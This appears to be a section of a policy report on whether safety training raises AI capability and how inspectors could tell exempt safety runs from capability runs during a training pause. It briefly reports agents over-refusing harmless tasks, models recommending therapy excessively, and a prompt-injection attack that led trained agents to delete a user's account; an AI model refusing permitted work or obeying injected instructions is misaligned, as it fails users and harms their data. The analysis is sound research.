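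The private version avoids most of these problems but depends more on the auditors, and therefore on their access to the companies. Commenters on the AI Futures Project's post thought this was a serious weakness. One pointed out that the only example of employee-level access at the time was METR's at Anthropic, and that a company could restrict such access as soon as an audit threatened its training plans. Another contrasted this with banking, where examiners have a legal right of entry that a bank can't really refuse.

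Congress could give auditors the same right, but one commenter estimated that this would take four to six years, including setting up an agency and writing its rules. Others replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. Speed matters because members of the AI Futures Project put the median date for Automated Coder between 2027 and 2030.

### Changes for a full halt

A minimum for safety spending makes sense in a slowdown, when companies might spend too little on it. In a halt, the rule also needs a maximum, because exempt work could keep advancing capabilities. It would have to limit the size of individual runs as well, because under the AI Futures Project's plan a company could spend its whole safety share on one very large training run.

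Spillover also matters more in a halt, where it may be the main source of progress, than in a slowdown, where it adds to capability research that the government has already decided to accept. In Gan's equations, if capability research stops completely but safety research continues on 25% of compute with the same spillover of 0.2, the company still reaches the endpoint in about 33 months. That assumes compute keeps doubling every six months, which a government serious about a halt would probably prevent. Even so, an authority could not apply the 25% figure to a halt without much better evidence that spillover is low.

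A halt would also eliminate the 5% of compute set aside for capability research. In a slowdown, the developer in the pathogen case could use part of that compute to repair its model without publishing anything. In a halt, the repair would have to use compute from the safety budget, so the rule would need to let developers make confidential repairs and show them only to inspectors.

Publishing capability insights is harder to defend during a halt than during a slowdown. The AI Futures Project would have auditors make sure that companies publish any capability progress, whereas the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid publishing research that brought superintelligence closer. Publication takes away a company's private advantage during a slowdown, but during a halt it would also give everyone outside the agreement a cheaper way to train powerful models, and companies inside could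 save the published improvements for when the halt ended. It would therefore make sense during a halt for companies to publish what they learn about safety but report capability insights to inspectors in confidence. Inspectors would have to decide which findings belonged in each category, but they could do so after seeing the results, without relying only on the developer's stated aim.

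## Does safety training make models more capable?

The AI Futures Project had to assume its rate of capability spillover. Researchers have measured a narrower effect, the change in a model's general ability after safety training. They compare the trained model either with the same model before the training or with a similar model without it. In one experiment a model lost nearly half its score on a maths test, and in another a model became clearly better at programming. The result depends heavily on what the training rewards, what other data the developer mixes in, and how large the model is.

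Let J(θ) be the average score on tests of general ability of a model with parameters θ. If safety training changes the parameters from θ_0 to θ, the change in capability is

Δ = J(θ) − J(θ_0)

*SAVeR²* (2026) proposes a safety training method for reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. It defines the "safety tax" on reasoning, usually called the "alignment tax" in older work, as a negative Δ. A positive Δ is capability spillover within the model itself. Safety work can also spill over when other developers copy its methods, but tests on a single model can't detect that.

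### How preference training works

Much safety training is preference training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that people had written. People then chose between the model's answers, and OpenAI used their choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers they would prefer. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the first model to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

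The reward model reads a prompt x and an answer y and outputs one number, r(x, y). Suppose a judge preferred answer y_w to answer y_l. The loss for that pair is

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that the judge prefers y_w. If the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores the rejected answer 2 points higher, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. Training reduces the average loss, so it raises the scores of preferred answers and lowers the scores of rejected ones. Ouyang and colleagues had each judge rank between four and nine answers at a time and used every pair in the ranking, so nine answers gave 36 comparisons.

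In the last step, the training software adjusts the first model to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_0(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability the model now gives answer y, and π_0(y|x) is the probability it gave before this step. If training has made an answer ten times as probable, the penalty is β × log 10, or about 2.3β. The average of log(π(y|x)/π_0(y|x)) over the model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. The penalty discourages large moves because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a model that moves too far may produce strange answers that score well but that people dislike.

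Neither formula has a term for safety. Suppose a user asks how much of a sedative to give a nervous dog, and the model writes one answer that calculates a dose and another that recommends calling a vet. Judges looking for helpfulness may pick the first, judges looking for harmlessness may pick the second, and judges looking for correct reasoning would check the arithmetic. The software then runs the same two steps on whichever answer they picked. On tasks that a program can check, the program's score of 1 or 0 can replace r without other changes to the procedure.

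Two of these aims, helpfulness and harmlessness, can conflict sharply even when the training method is the same. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) collected a separate set of comparisons for each aim. For helpfulness, workers asked the model for help and chose the better of two answers. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into doing harm and marked the more harmful answer. A reward model trained on only one set did much worse than chance on the other, but one trained on both learned to favour help in ordinary cases and polite refusal in harmful ones.

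### Creating an ability and making one easier to use

A model may score higher after training because it has learned to do something new, or because it now does reliably what it could already do occasionally. The second kind of gain is called elicitation. For example, if a model solves a programming problem in 5% of attempts, someone who runs it 50 times and can recognise a correct solution has a 92% chance of getting one. Training that raises the success rate to 90% saves that person many attempts, but the solution was already within reach. If the model had never solved the problem in a million attempts before training, reaching 90% would mean it had gained a new ability.

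Bai and colleagues asked whether their training taught the model new skills or drew out existing ones, and called the question "subtle, perhaps ill-defined". For much of the training, the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. They noted that generating many answers and keeping only the best gives a similar pattern, and conjectured that the training mostly selected from things the model could already write. The distinction can also become less clear over a long run. Each round makes slightly better attempts common, and the next round can select from those, so after many rounds the model may do things it practically never did at the start.

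A pause is meant mainly to stop developers from creating dangerous new abilities, but eliciting existing abilities can matter almost as much. For example, an agent that must complete 20 steps in a row to break into a computer network will finish in 12% of attempts if it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, and in 67% if it succeeds at each step 98% of the time. The more reliable agent may have learned nothing new about any single step, yet it is far more dangerous. Elicitation also lets people use an ability even if they don't know how to write a good prompt or check an answer.

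Safety testers often try to elicit a model's abilities before its release. If they already know the most it can do, training that makes those abilities easier to use changes the risk less than training that adds new ones. An authority could therefore more readily allow some training that draws out existing abilities in a well-tested model than in one nobody has examined closely.

Refusal training can instead make an ability harder to use without removing it, and someone who has the parameters may be able to train the refusals away. An authority shouldn't subtract that kind of loss from a real gain elsewhere. For example, if a model has become better at programming, the authority should count that gain in full even if the model now refuses chemistry questions.

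### Early results, 2021 to 2024

The first experiments tested a common fear that safety training would weaken models so much that developers would not bother with it. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) found that modest interventions to make models helpful, honest and harmless worked better as models grew, and did not reduce the performance of large ones.

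The results for InstructGPT were more mixed. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used roughly 13,000 prompts for written demonstrations, 33,000 for rankings and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. On tasks such as summarising a given text, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

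But scores fell on some public tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these drops by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded the model for predicting ordinary pretraining text well. Judges liked the resulting answers about as much as before. If developers need this remedy in a safety run, an exemption would have to allow some pretraining data whose only purpose is to preserve capability.

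Most of InstructGPT's improvement looks like elicitation of abilities GPT-3 already had. Training on a few tens of thousands of prompts taught the 1.3-billion-parameter model to do what people asked, but is unlikely to have given it more knowledge than a model over a hundred times its size. Adding good examples to GPT-3's prompt also closed part of the gap, so that contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT 71% of the time instead of 85%. The experiment is weak evidence about safety training in the narrow sense, because the contractors put helpfulness first during training and prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations.

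Bai and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, to be both helpful and harmless. The small models did worse after training across a wide range of tests, a loss the researchers called "severe alignment taxes". The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before on tests without worked examples in the prompt, and about as well as before when examples were included. This also suggests that the training elicited abilities the models already had, since a few examples in the prompt were enough for a model without the training to match one with it. The large models improved on all the tests of knowledge, language and reasoning that the researchers used except TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

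Bai and colleagues also gave the same training to models that had already learned to write Python. The models became better at programming, though the training contained ordinary conversation and no programming lessons. The researchers thought the models had probably become better at following instructions in general. Exempting this training would have let models improve at a skill that many pauses are meant to hold back.

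The results don't show what harmlessness training does by itself, because the models learned from both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Earlier in the project, many models had learned too much from the harmlessness data and too little from the helpfulness data, and they recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues explained that a model can score well on harmful requests by saying it can't answer, which requires little more than recognising such requests. Learning to do this is easy and adds little to general ability, but it can make the model less useful.

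The effect of size is the most important finding in this early work, because experiments on small models can show the opposite of the effect in larger models. Bai and colleagues warned about this. But their largest model is small and old by 2026 standards, and it had no training in long reasoning or in working as an agent, so the results can't settle how safety training affects the capabilities of current frontier models.

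Preference training soon became a standard part of making commercial assistants, and critics argued that research on it had done more harm than good. Paul Christiano, who worked on it from 2017 to 2020, replied in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in 2023. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is preference training with human judges.) Christiano still stood behind his reasons for doing the work and did not find the critics persuasive. But he did not consider such research automatically beneficial, and he rejected a vague association between progress in preference training and progress in alignment. He thought the research should address real alignment problems, a condition that an exemption for all preference training would ignore.

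Safety scores can also rise because models have become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared dozens of chat models on general capability, training compute and many common safety benchmarks, and found that scores on many of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. For example, on a benchmark that counts false statements, a model that knows more facts will score better even if it is no more inclined to tell the truth. The paper defines differential safety progress as technical improvement that raises safety properties disproportionately compared with other properties. A benchmark that tracks capability cannot detect this kind of progress.

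This correlation makes a better safety score poor evidence that a training run was mainly safety work. It doesn't show that safety training raises capability, because it comes from comparing different models, not one model before and after training. Ren and colleagues also point out that a low correlation with capability doesn't guarantee a good benchmark, since the benchmark may measure nothing useful.

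### Refusal training and reasoning

The alignment tax reappeared in a large reasoning model. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. They tried two kinds of reply, one with a short, fixed piece of reasoning before a direct refusal and one with long reasoning, taken from a dataset called SafeChain. They measured accuracy on competition maths, other maths problems and graduate-level science questions, and counted how often the model gave a harmful answer to 1,000 harmful questions it had not seen.

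| Model | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After refusals with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on the short refusals made the model very safe by this measure, but worse at reasoning than it was before it learned to reason at length. Its score on one maths test fell from 91.6% to 48.8%. The training took ten minutes on eight chips, so even a tiny run can greatly change a model's measured capability.

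The model probably learned from the short examples to reason briefly as well as to refuse. Every example showed it thinking briefly and then stopping, and a model that does this on hard maths problems will get many of them wrong. The smaller loss from the long reasoning examples fits this explanation. If it is right, the model may have kept much of its mathematical ability but stopped using it, and a little further training on reasoning might restore its performance. Test scores alone can't show whether the model lost the ability or stopped using it.

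The training also did not reliably make the models safer. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other models built from the same base. After training on the long-reasoning refusals, a model that DeepSeek had trained to reason lost only 1 percentage point on the science questions, but its harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. The third model, LIMO, lost 8 points and gave harmful answers slightly more often. However, earlier researchers who used the same long-reasoning data had reported gains on some reasoning tests. Training only on refusals is also a harsh test, and commercial developers normally avoid such training.

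Some researchers regard the safety tax as unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a loss of general performance that fine-tuning on safety data will "inevitably" cause. Others are trying to remove it. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several attempts, including one that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning and trains the rest for safety. The method in *SAVeR²* first teaches the model to reason about safety, then selects examples of moderate difficulty, then uses reinforcement learning with several checkable rewards.

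Safety training that protected a model's reasoning would be more attractive to developers, but it would give an authority less assurance that exempt training holds capability down. A run that rewards safe answers and protects reasoning is harder to distinguish from general post-training than a run that trains the model on 1,000 refusals.

Refusal training can damage agents even more than it damages models that only answer questions. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, review studies of training against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a document or web page the agent reads. Agents with this training failed at the first step on 47–77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original model. They had learned to react to suspicious words, which many ordinary tasks also contain. When an attack avoided such words by presenting the deletion of a user's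 account as a routine software test, a trained model deleted the account in 78% of cases.

Li and Zhao reject the idea of a trade-off between capability and safety because these agents lost both. They propose using controls outside the model to limit what an agent is allowed to do, and developers could still add these during a training pause. However, their evidence concerns one family of defences, and training for broader good conduct has produced very different results.

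### Alignment during pretraining

Developers can also try to improve a model's alignment before post-training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied the text about AI in the training data. In one version, about 1% of the text consisted of synthetic documents in which AI systems had a tempting chance to misbehave but chose to act well. The researchers gave the models short scenarios with two possible actions and recorded how often the models chose the misaligned one.

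The rate fell from 45% to 9% on questions related to the artificial documents, and from 40% to 6% on questions from other sources. Much of the advantage remained after both models received identical post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose misaligned actions 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the artificial documents.

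The average score on seven capability tests fell from 49% to 45% when the documents appeared throughout pretraining, and to 47% when they appeared only near the end. Some scores changed more than the average. Accuracy on easy science questions fell from 85% to 74% with the documents throughout pretraining, but only to 83% with them near the end. Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat the training runs, so they don't know how much of the difference came from chance. They also point out that their models are far behind the frontier and that choosing between two written actions is a simple test of alignment.

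The timing of the documents matters for a pause. Training one of these models from scratch takes about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, so it would need approval under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Tice and colleagues also tried training a finished base model on another billion tokens, half from artificial documents and half from ordinary text. That takes only about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. After post-training, this model chose misaligned actions 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such documents throughout. If this holds for larger models, developers could get most of the benefit without pretraining a new one. But an exemption limited to post-training would exclude even this smaller training run, since it continues pretraining.

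### Training for general good conduct

OpenAI's experiment with beneficial traits is the clearest recent case of safety training coinciding with higher capability. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) described 15 traits, such as truthfulness, willingness to accept correction and caution about irreversible harm. A language model then generated difficult conversations, each with criteria for a good answer, in 12 fields including health, law and engineering. In one scenario, a good answer would involve rolling out a risky software update in stages.

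The researchers trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of compute. They trained one on OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning data. For the other, they replaced 5% of that data with the trait conversations and rewarded answers that met the criteria. The second model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment, safety and health, by an average of 9.1 percentage points, and significantly worse on three. It also did better on all four capability and instruction-following tests that the paper reports.

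| Test | Standard training | With 5% trait data | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 71.5% | 76.2% | +4.7 (2.2 to 7.1) |
| Competition maths (HMMT) | 66.2% | 71.0% | +4.8 (−1.1 to 10.7) |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | 23.4% | 30.5% | +7.1 (4.8 to 9.4) |
| Following instructions | 16.4% | 17.6% | +1.2 (−3.5 to 5.9) |

Jagadeesh and colleagues present these figures as a sign that trait training does not harm capability. The figures are more worrying for a pause, because they suggest that such training may increase capability. The second model solved about 30% more of the software tasks, and the gains in both science and software engineering are too large to attribute to chance in the choice of test questions. The comparison uses only one model of each kind, so some of the difference could still come from random variation between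 training runs.

The experiment does not show what caused the gain. The traits include being open about uncertainty and about how the model reached its answer. A model that checks its assumptions in a medical conversation might also check them when it writes a program. That would be elicitation, since the model would be making more careful use of knowledge it already had. Or the gain may have come only from the variety that the new conversations added to the training data.

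Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions instead of the traits. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests of alignment and health, while the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven. So the better conduct came from the reward and not only from the choice of conversations. Because the ten tests did not include software engineering or science questions, the comparison can't show whether the trait rewards also caused the gains in capability.

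When the researchers in this study used only health conversations for the 5%, the model improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health, including one on whether it cheats when a programming task is impossible. An authority that exempts safety training in one field therefore can't assume that the effects will stay in that field. Jagadeesh and colleagues add on OpenAI's alignment blog that the company uses health data throughout training to serve its users, and that models trained on a lot of it do especially well on tests of alignment and safety. Data that a company collects for its product can apparently also make the model better behaved.

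A drawback was that the trait model refused more requests. It refused 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5% for the standard model, and 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2%. Refusals don't explain the better results, because the trait model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only cases in which neither model refused.

A developer could not copy this experiment exactly during a pause, because both models received a large amount of ordinary reinforcement learning, which a pause would probably stop. The experiment tested only the effect of replacing a small part of that training with trait data, so it does not show how much a finished model would gain from trait training alone. The gain might be smaller if the traits help mainly by shaping what the model learns from ordinary tasks.

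### Repairs that preserve capability

Developers often need narrower safety training that fixes one fault without changing anything else. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned this task to AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents worked on ten faults, including deception, flattery, obedience to jailbreaks and hiding uncertainty, in models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent had up to 48 hours to read earlier research and repeatedly propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip and check the scores.

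The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. On the seven faults for which experienced human researchers had proposed methods, the agents' best method beat the best human proposal, though the humans could not revise theirs after seeing results.

The researchers rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's scores on general knowledge, school maths or following instructions. For three of the seven faults, no human proposal both passed this check and improved the overall safety score. Repairing a fault without losing ability is possible, but it takes some searching.

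"Preserving capability" here means only that a model's score did not fall clearly below the original's. The check set no upper limit, so a method that made the model much better at maths would have passed. A lower limit is enough for a developer worried about the alignment tax, but an authority enforcing a pause would also need an upper limit and tests of dangerous skills such as hacking. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may have changed abilities they didn't measure.

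Some features of the experiment made large gains unlikely. The rules barred the agents from training a model on text from a larger or more capable one, so the model could not gain new knowledge that way. In 74% of the methods, the agents built training examples from the model's own answers. Half an hour on one chip allows at most about 2 × 10^18 FLOP, a tiny fraction of the level at which the draft treaty requires approval. Conditions like these could make a permitted repair safer without anyone having to judge its purpose.

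In an early trial on a much stronger model, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an alignment test, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. This suggests that fixing known faults in a frontier model may need very little data. The test covered only the ten faults, and the researchers did not check whether the improvements would last through a long period of further reinforcement learning.

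### From test scores to a spillover rate

None of these experiments produces the number that a compute budget needs. For training, a direct measurement would start with three copies of one model. The researchers would leave the first alone, give the second safety training, and give the third the same amount of capability training. The spillover rate would then be

(J_safety − J_start) / (J_capability − J_start)

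If the untouched model scored 60, the safety-trained model 61 and the capability-trained model 65, the rate would be 0.2, the value the AI Futures Project assumed. Huang et al. and Chen et al. compared models before and after safety training, but neither team trained a third copy for capability. Jagadeesh et al. compared two mixtures of training.

Taken at face value, OpenAI's result implies a rate above 1 for that last 5% of training, because the trait data raised the science and software scores more than the standard data it replaced. This probably overstates the general effect. A model that has already had extensive standard training may gain little from more of it, so almost any useful new data could look good by comparison. A safety research programme also includes interpretability, failed experiments and other work that may never improve a model. Still, the result is a good reason not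 to treat 0.2 as a safe upper limit for training in general good conduct.

The choice of tests also affects such a calculation. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites an analysis in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks could largely no longer distinguish between the best models, and a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A difference of 2 to 4 points from single training runs, like the one Tice and colleagues found, is weak evidence of a real change in ability, but the 31-point fall in the refusal experiment is much harder to dismiss.

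The evidence supports different expectations for different types of safety training:

| Type of training | Likely change in capability | Strength of evidence | What the studies did not measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Down, sometimes sharply, if the data contains only refusals; little change after careful repairs | Moderate. Huang and colleagues found large losses in three models, and Li and Zhao report failures in agents | Whether models lose an ability or stop using it; effects on current frontier models |
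| Harmlessness preferences | Little change in ability, but less useful answers if overdone | Weak. Bai and colleagues saw evasive answers but tested general ability after mixed training | The effect of harmlessness training alone |
| Mixed helpfulness and harmlessness preferences | Down in small models, up in larger ones, mostly through elicitation | Moderate for models of 2022, weak for those of 2026 | Long reasoning and work as an agent |
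| Honesty | Little change from narrow repairs; possibly up if the training also rewards correct work | Weak. Chen and colleagues repaired several kinds of dishonesty in small models without clear losses | Gains in capability, since the check looked only for losses; abilities beyond knowledge, maths and instructions |
| General traits | Up after reinforcement learning; slightly down after alignment pretraining | Moderate for the gain that Jagadeesh and colleagues found; weak for the loss that Tice and colleagues found | Variation between training runs; the cause of the gain; trait training without ordinary training alongside it |

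## Can an inspector tell a safety run from a capability run?

Safety training sometimes raises a model's capability and sometimes lowers it, so an authority that exempts safety training has to judge individual runs, often before they start. Its inspectors could judge a run by the developer's stated purpose, its training data, its method, its size, or the change they measure in the model afterwards.

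A hypothetical training run makes these tests easier to compare. During a pause, a developer finds that its 100-billion-parameter model gives harmful answers to 20% of the dangerous requests in a test. The developer collects 100,000 comparisons between pairs of answers. Judges picked the less harmful answer in 30% of the comparisons and the more helpful one in the other 70%. The developer trains a reward model on the whole set and uses it for reinforcement learning. Afterwards, the model gives harmful answers to 3% of the dangerous requests, and its score on a coding test has risen from 50% to 52%.

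The developer can honestly defend collecting helpfulness comparisons, because a model trained too heavily on harmlessness comparisons tends to become evasive. But a company that only wanted a better product would collect the same helpfulness comparisons.

### Stated purpose

An inspector who judges a run by its purpose reads the developer's application, and perhaps the internal plans and messages behind it. In the hypothetical case, the developer truthfully writes that it wants to reduce harmful answers, so the run qualifies for the exemption.

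This test stops developers who admit that they want a better programmer. It also lets the authority punish a developer who lies, if someone reports the lie. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogues 28 mechanisms for checking that companies and governments obey limits on AI research. Scher considers whistleblowers one of the best ways to detect secret projects. His model is a US financial regulator's programme that pays informants 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. An authority could also ask five or more employees from different divisions to sign statements that no prohibited work is under way. That would be cheap, but Scher thinks it would be ineffective against a highly competent violator.

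Purpose can be a poor guide even when nobody lies. The developer's alignment team may want the run because it reduces harmful answers, while the product team wants the two extra points in coding. The company can tell the inspector only the first reason and still be telling the truth. If a more candid company described the same run as a product improvement, because customers had complained about dangerous advice, the inspector would have to refuse it.

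### Training data

An inspector can learn much more by reading the data. If a developer fine-tunes a model on written refusals, the examples largely determine what the model learns, so an inspector who finds thousands of programming problems in the file knows something is wrong.

The invented run is harder to judge. Its harmlessness comparisons clearly qualify and its helpfulness comparisons don't, so the rule has to set a minimum share of safety data and specify how to count it. The dataset is 70% helpfulness by number of comparisons, but about 90% by tokens if the helpfulness answers average 800 tokens and the harmlessness answers 200. The developer can also change how much each comparison counts in the loss without changing the dataset, so the inspector needs the training code too.

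In reinforcement learning, an inspector cannot tell from the prompts alone what a model will learn, because that also depends on the reward. For example, a developer could use the same medical questions to reward either admitting uncertainty or getting the diagnosis right. The inspector would also need to examine the reward model or scoring program, and the instructions the developer gave its judges.

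A strict rule on training data would reject some genuine safety runs, including any that mixed in ordinary pretraining text to preserve the model's abilities, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. A looser rule might admit OpenAI's conversations about good conduct, which may also have made its model better at software engineering. An inspector would find no disguised capability data in those conversations.

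Scher finds it hard to define which improvements in data an agreement should prohibit. He suggests limiting the amount of AI-generated data, the models that may generate it, or the subjects it covers. A tight limit on AI-generated data would block Constitutional AI, in which the model writes and revises its own training examples. A limit on subjects seems more promising. Scher suggests that code might make up no more than 5% of a model's training data, to keep models from learning to do AI research. An authority could apply the same cap to exempt runs. The developer in the invented case might then have to remove programming questions from its helpfulness data. The coding gain might remain, since Bai and colleagues saw models improve at programming after training on ordinary conversation.

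### Method

Scher proposes that inspectors review training code on monitored computers for new methods. Developers would submit all the code for a run, and inspectors would confirm, probably with automated tools, that every algorithm was either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. This could stop a developer who had made a discovery in a small secret data centre from using it in a large run.

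The invented run uses standard preference training, so it passes. A run on 100,000 comparisons between correct and incorrect programs would pass too, because the training code could be identical except for the name of the data file. But a new way of training models to be honest would fail because it was new, even if it did not affect any other ability.

Reviewing the training method therefore can't separate safety runs from capability runs. It is better at reducing the risk that exempt research will make all training cheaper, because developers limited to known methods in exempt runs are less likely to discover better ones.

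### Size

The size of a run is the easiest thing to check, because an inspector can estimate it from the number of chips and the hours they ran, without reading any data. Suppose the developer uses 100,000 prompts and the model writes eight 1,000-token answers to each. Generating and training on these answers takes about eight operations per parameter per token, or 6.4 × 10^20 FLOP. Training and running the reward model might bring the total to 9 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a tenth of the level at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires approval.

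Many capability experiments are no larger than the invented run. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips, or about 10^21 FLOP, for roughly half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A limit that permits the invented run would therefore also permit experiments like those behind many past advances. Scher adds that researchers often need larger experiments to learn which ideas still work at scale, so a limit would slow them down even if it didn't stop them. It would also stop a large honesty programme that had little effect on capability.

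The compute needed for a given level of capability is also falling. In his post of 4 December 2026 on measuring capabilities, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP. He credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability, though he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Discussing the post on LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) noted that the figure includes reinforcement learning and called it bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another commenter replied that Anthropic's strongest models may still have used more. Either way, an authority that set a limit on the size of training runs at the start of a long pause would have to keep lowering it.

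Kaplan was responding to a proposal to pace development by pretraining loss instead of compute. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published his company's loss figures since GPT-3.5. He suggested that developers agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A model trained with a better algorithm reaches a lower loss with the same compute, so loss reflects progress that compute doesn't measure.

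But loss doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining. Oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, gives the figures he used to illustrate this:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored 12 points below o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from Pachocki's graph that almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.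 It also notes a concern that a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may have distorted the graph.

Kaplan's figures matter for a safety exemption, though he was not writing about one, because safety training takes place mostly in post-training, the same stage that produced these gains. An inspector cannot tell from loss, or from a limit set for pretraining, which kind of post-training a developer is doing. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

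Kaplan also objects that developers can shift the loss by changing how they train the model or format the test, and that a limit on loss would push them towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. He prefers to combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

### Measured effect

An inspector can also test the model before and after training, regardless of how the developer trained it. This comes closest to measuring what a pause is meant to control. It would expose a capability run described as safety work, provided the gain was large and the tests covered the skills that improved.

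An inspector can easily confirm that harmful answers fell in the invented run. On 500 dangerous requests, a drop from 20% to 3% has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points, which is how much the result would typically vary with the particular questions in the test. The 17-point drop is almost nine times that, so chance can't plausibly explain it.

The coding gain is much harder to confirm. If each version of the model answers a separate random sample of n questions and has a true success rate p, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

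√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

With both rates near 50%, this is roughly √(0.5/n). If the authority allows a gain of up to 1 point, an inspector would make mistakes at these rates:

| Questions per version | Standard error | 95% interval for a measured gain of 2 points | Chance of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.2 points | −4.2 to 8.2 | 38% |
| 2,000 | 1.6 points | −1.1 to 5.1 | 26% |
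| 10,000 | 0.7 points | 0.6 to 3.4 | 8% |

The last column gives the chance of wrongly failing a run, which is the same as the chance of wrongly passing one. With 500 questions, an honest run that doesn't improve coding at all has a 38% chance of failing, and a run that improves it by 2 points has the same chance of passing.

Giving both versions the same questions makes the comparison more precise, because some of the luck cancels out. If the two versions get different results on only 10% of the questions, the standard error on 500 questions falls to about 1.4 points. A measured gain of 2 points would still be consistent with no gain. Even a very large test wouldn't remove the variation between training runs, since a second run on the same data might produce a slightly different score. Realistic programming tasks also take a long time to write and run, so an inspector may not have 10,000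 of them.

Small gains can add up even when each is within the margin of error. After ten runs that each add 2 points, the model would be 20 points better at coding. Inspectors should compare each new version with the model as it stood when the pause began, as well as with the previous version, because a 20-point gain would be obvious even on a test of 500 questions.

Some runs sincerely meant to improve safety would rightly fail this test, as OpenAI's training in good conduct might have. An authority could still allow such a run if it thought the better conduct justified the gain in capability, but it would have to decide how much added capability to accept for a given improvement in conduct.

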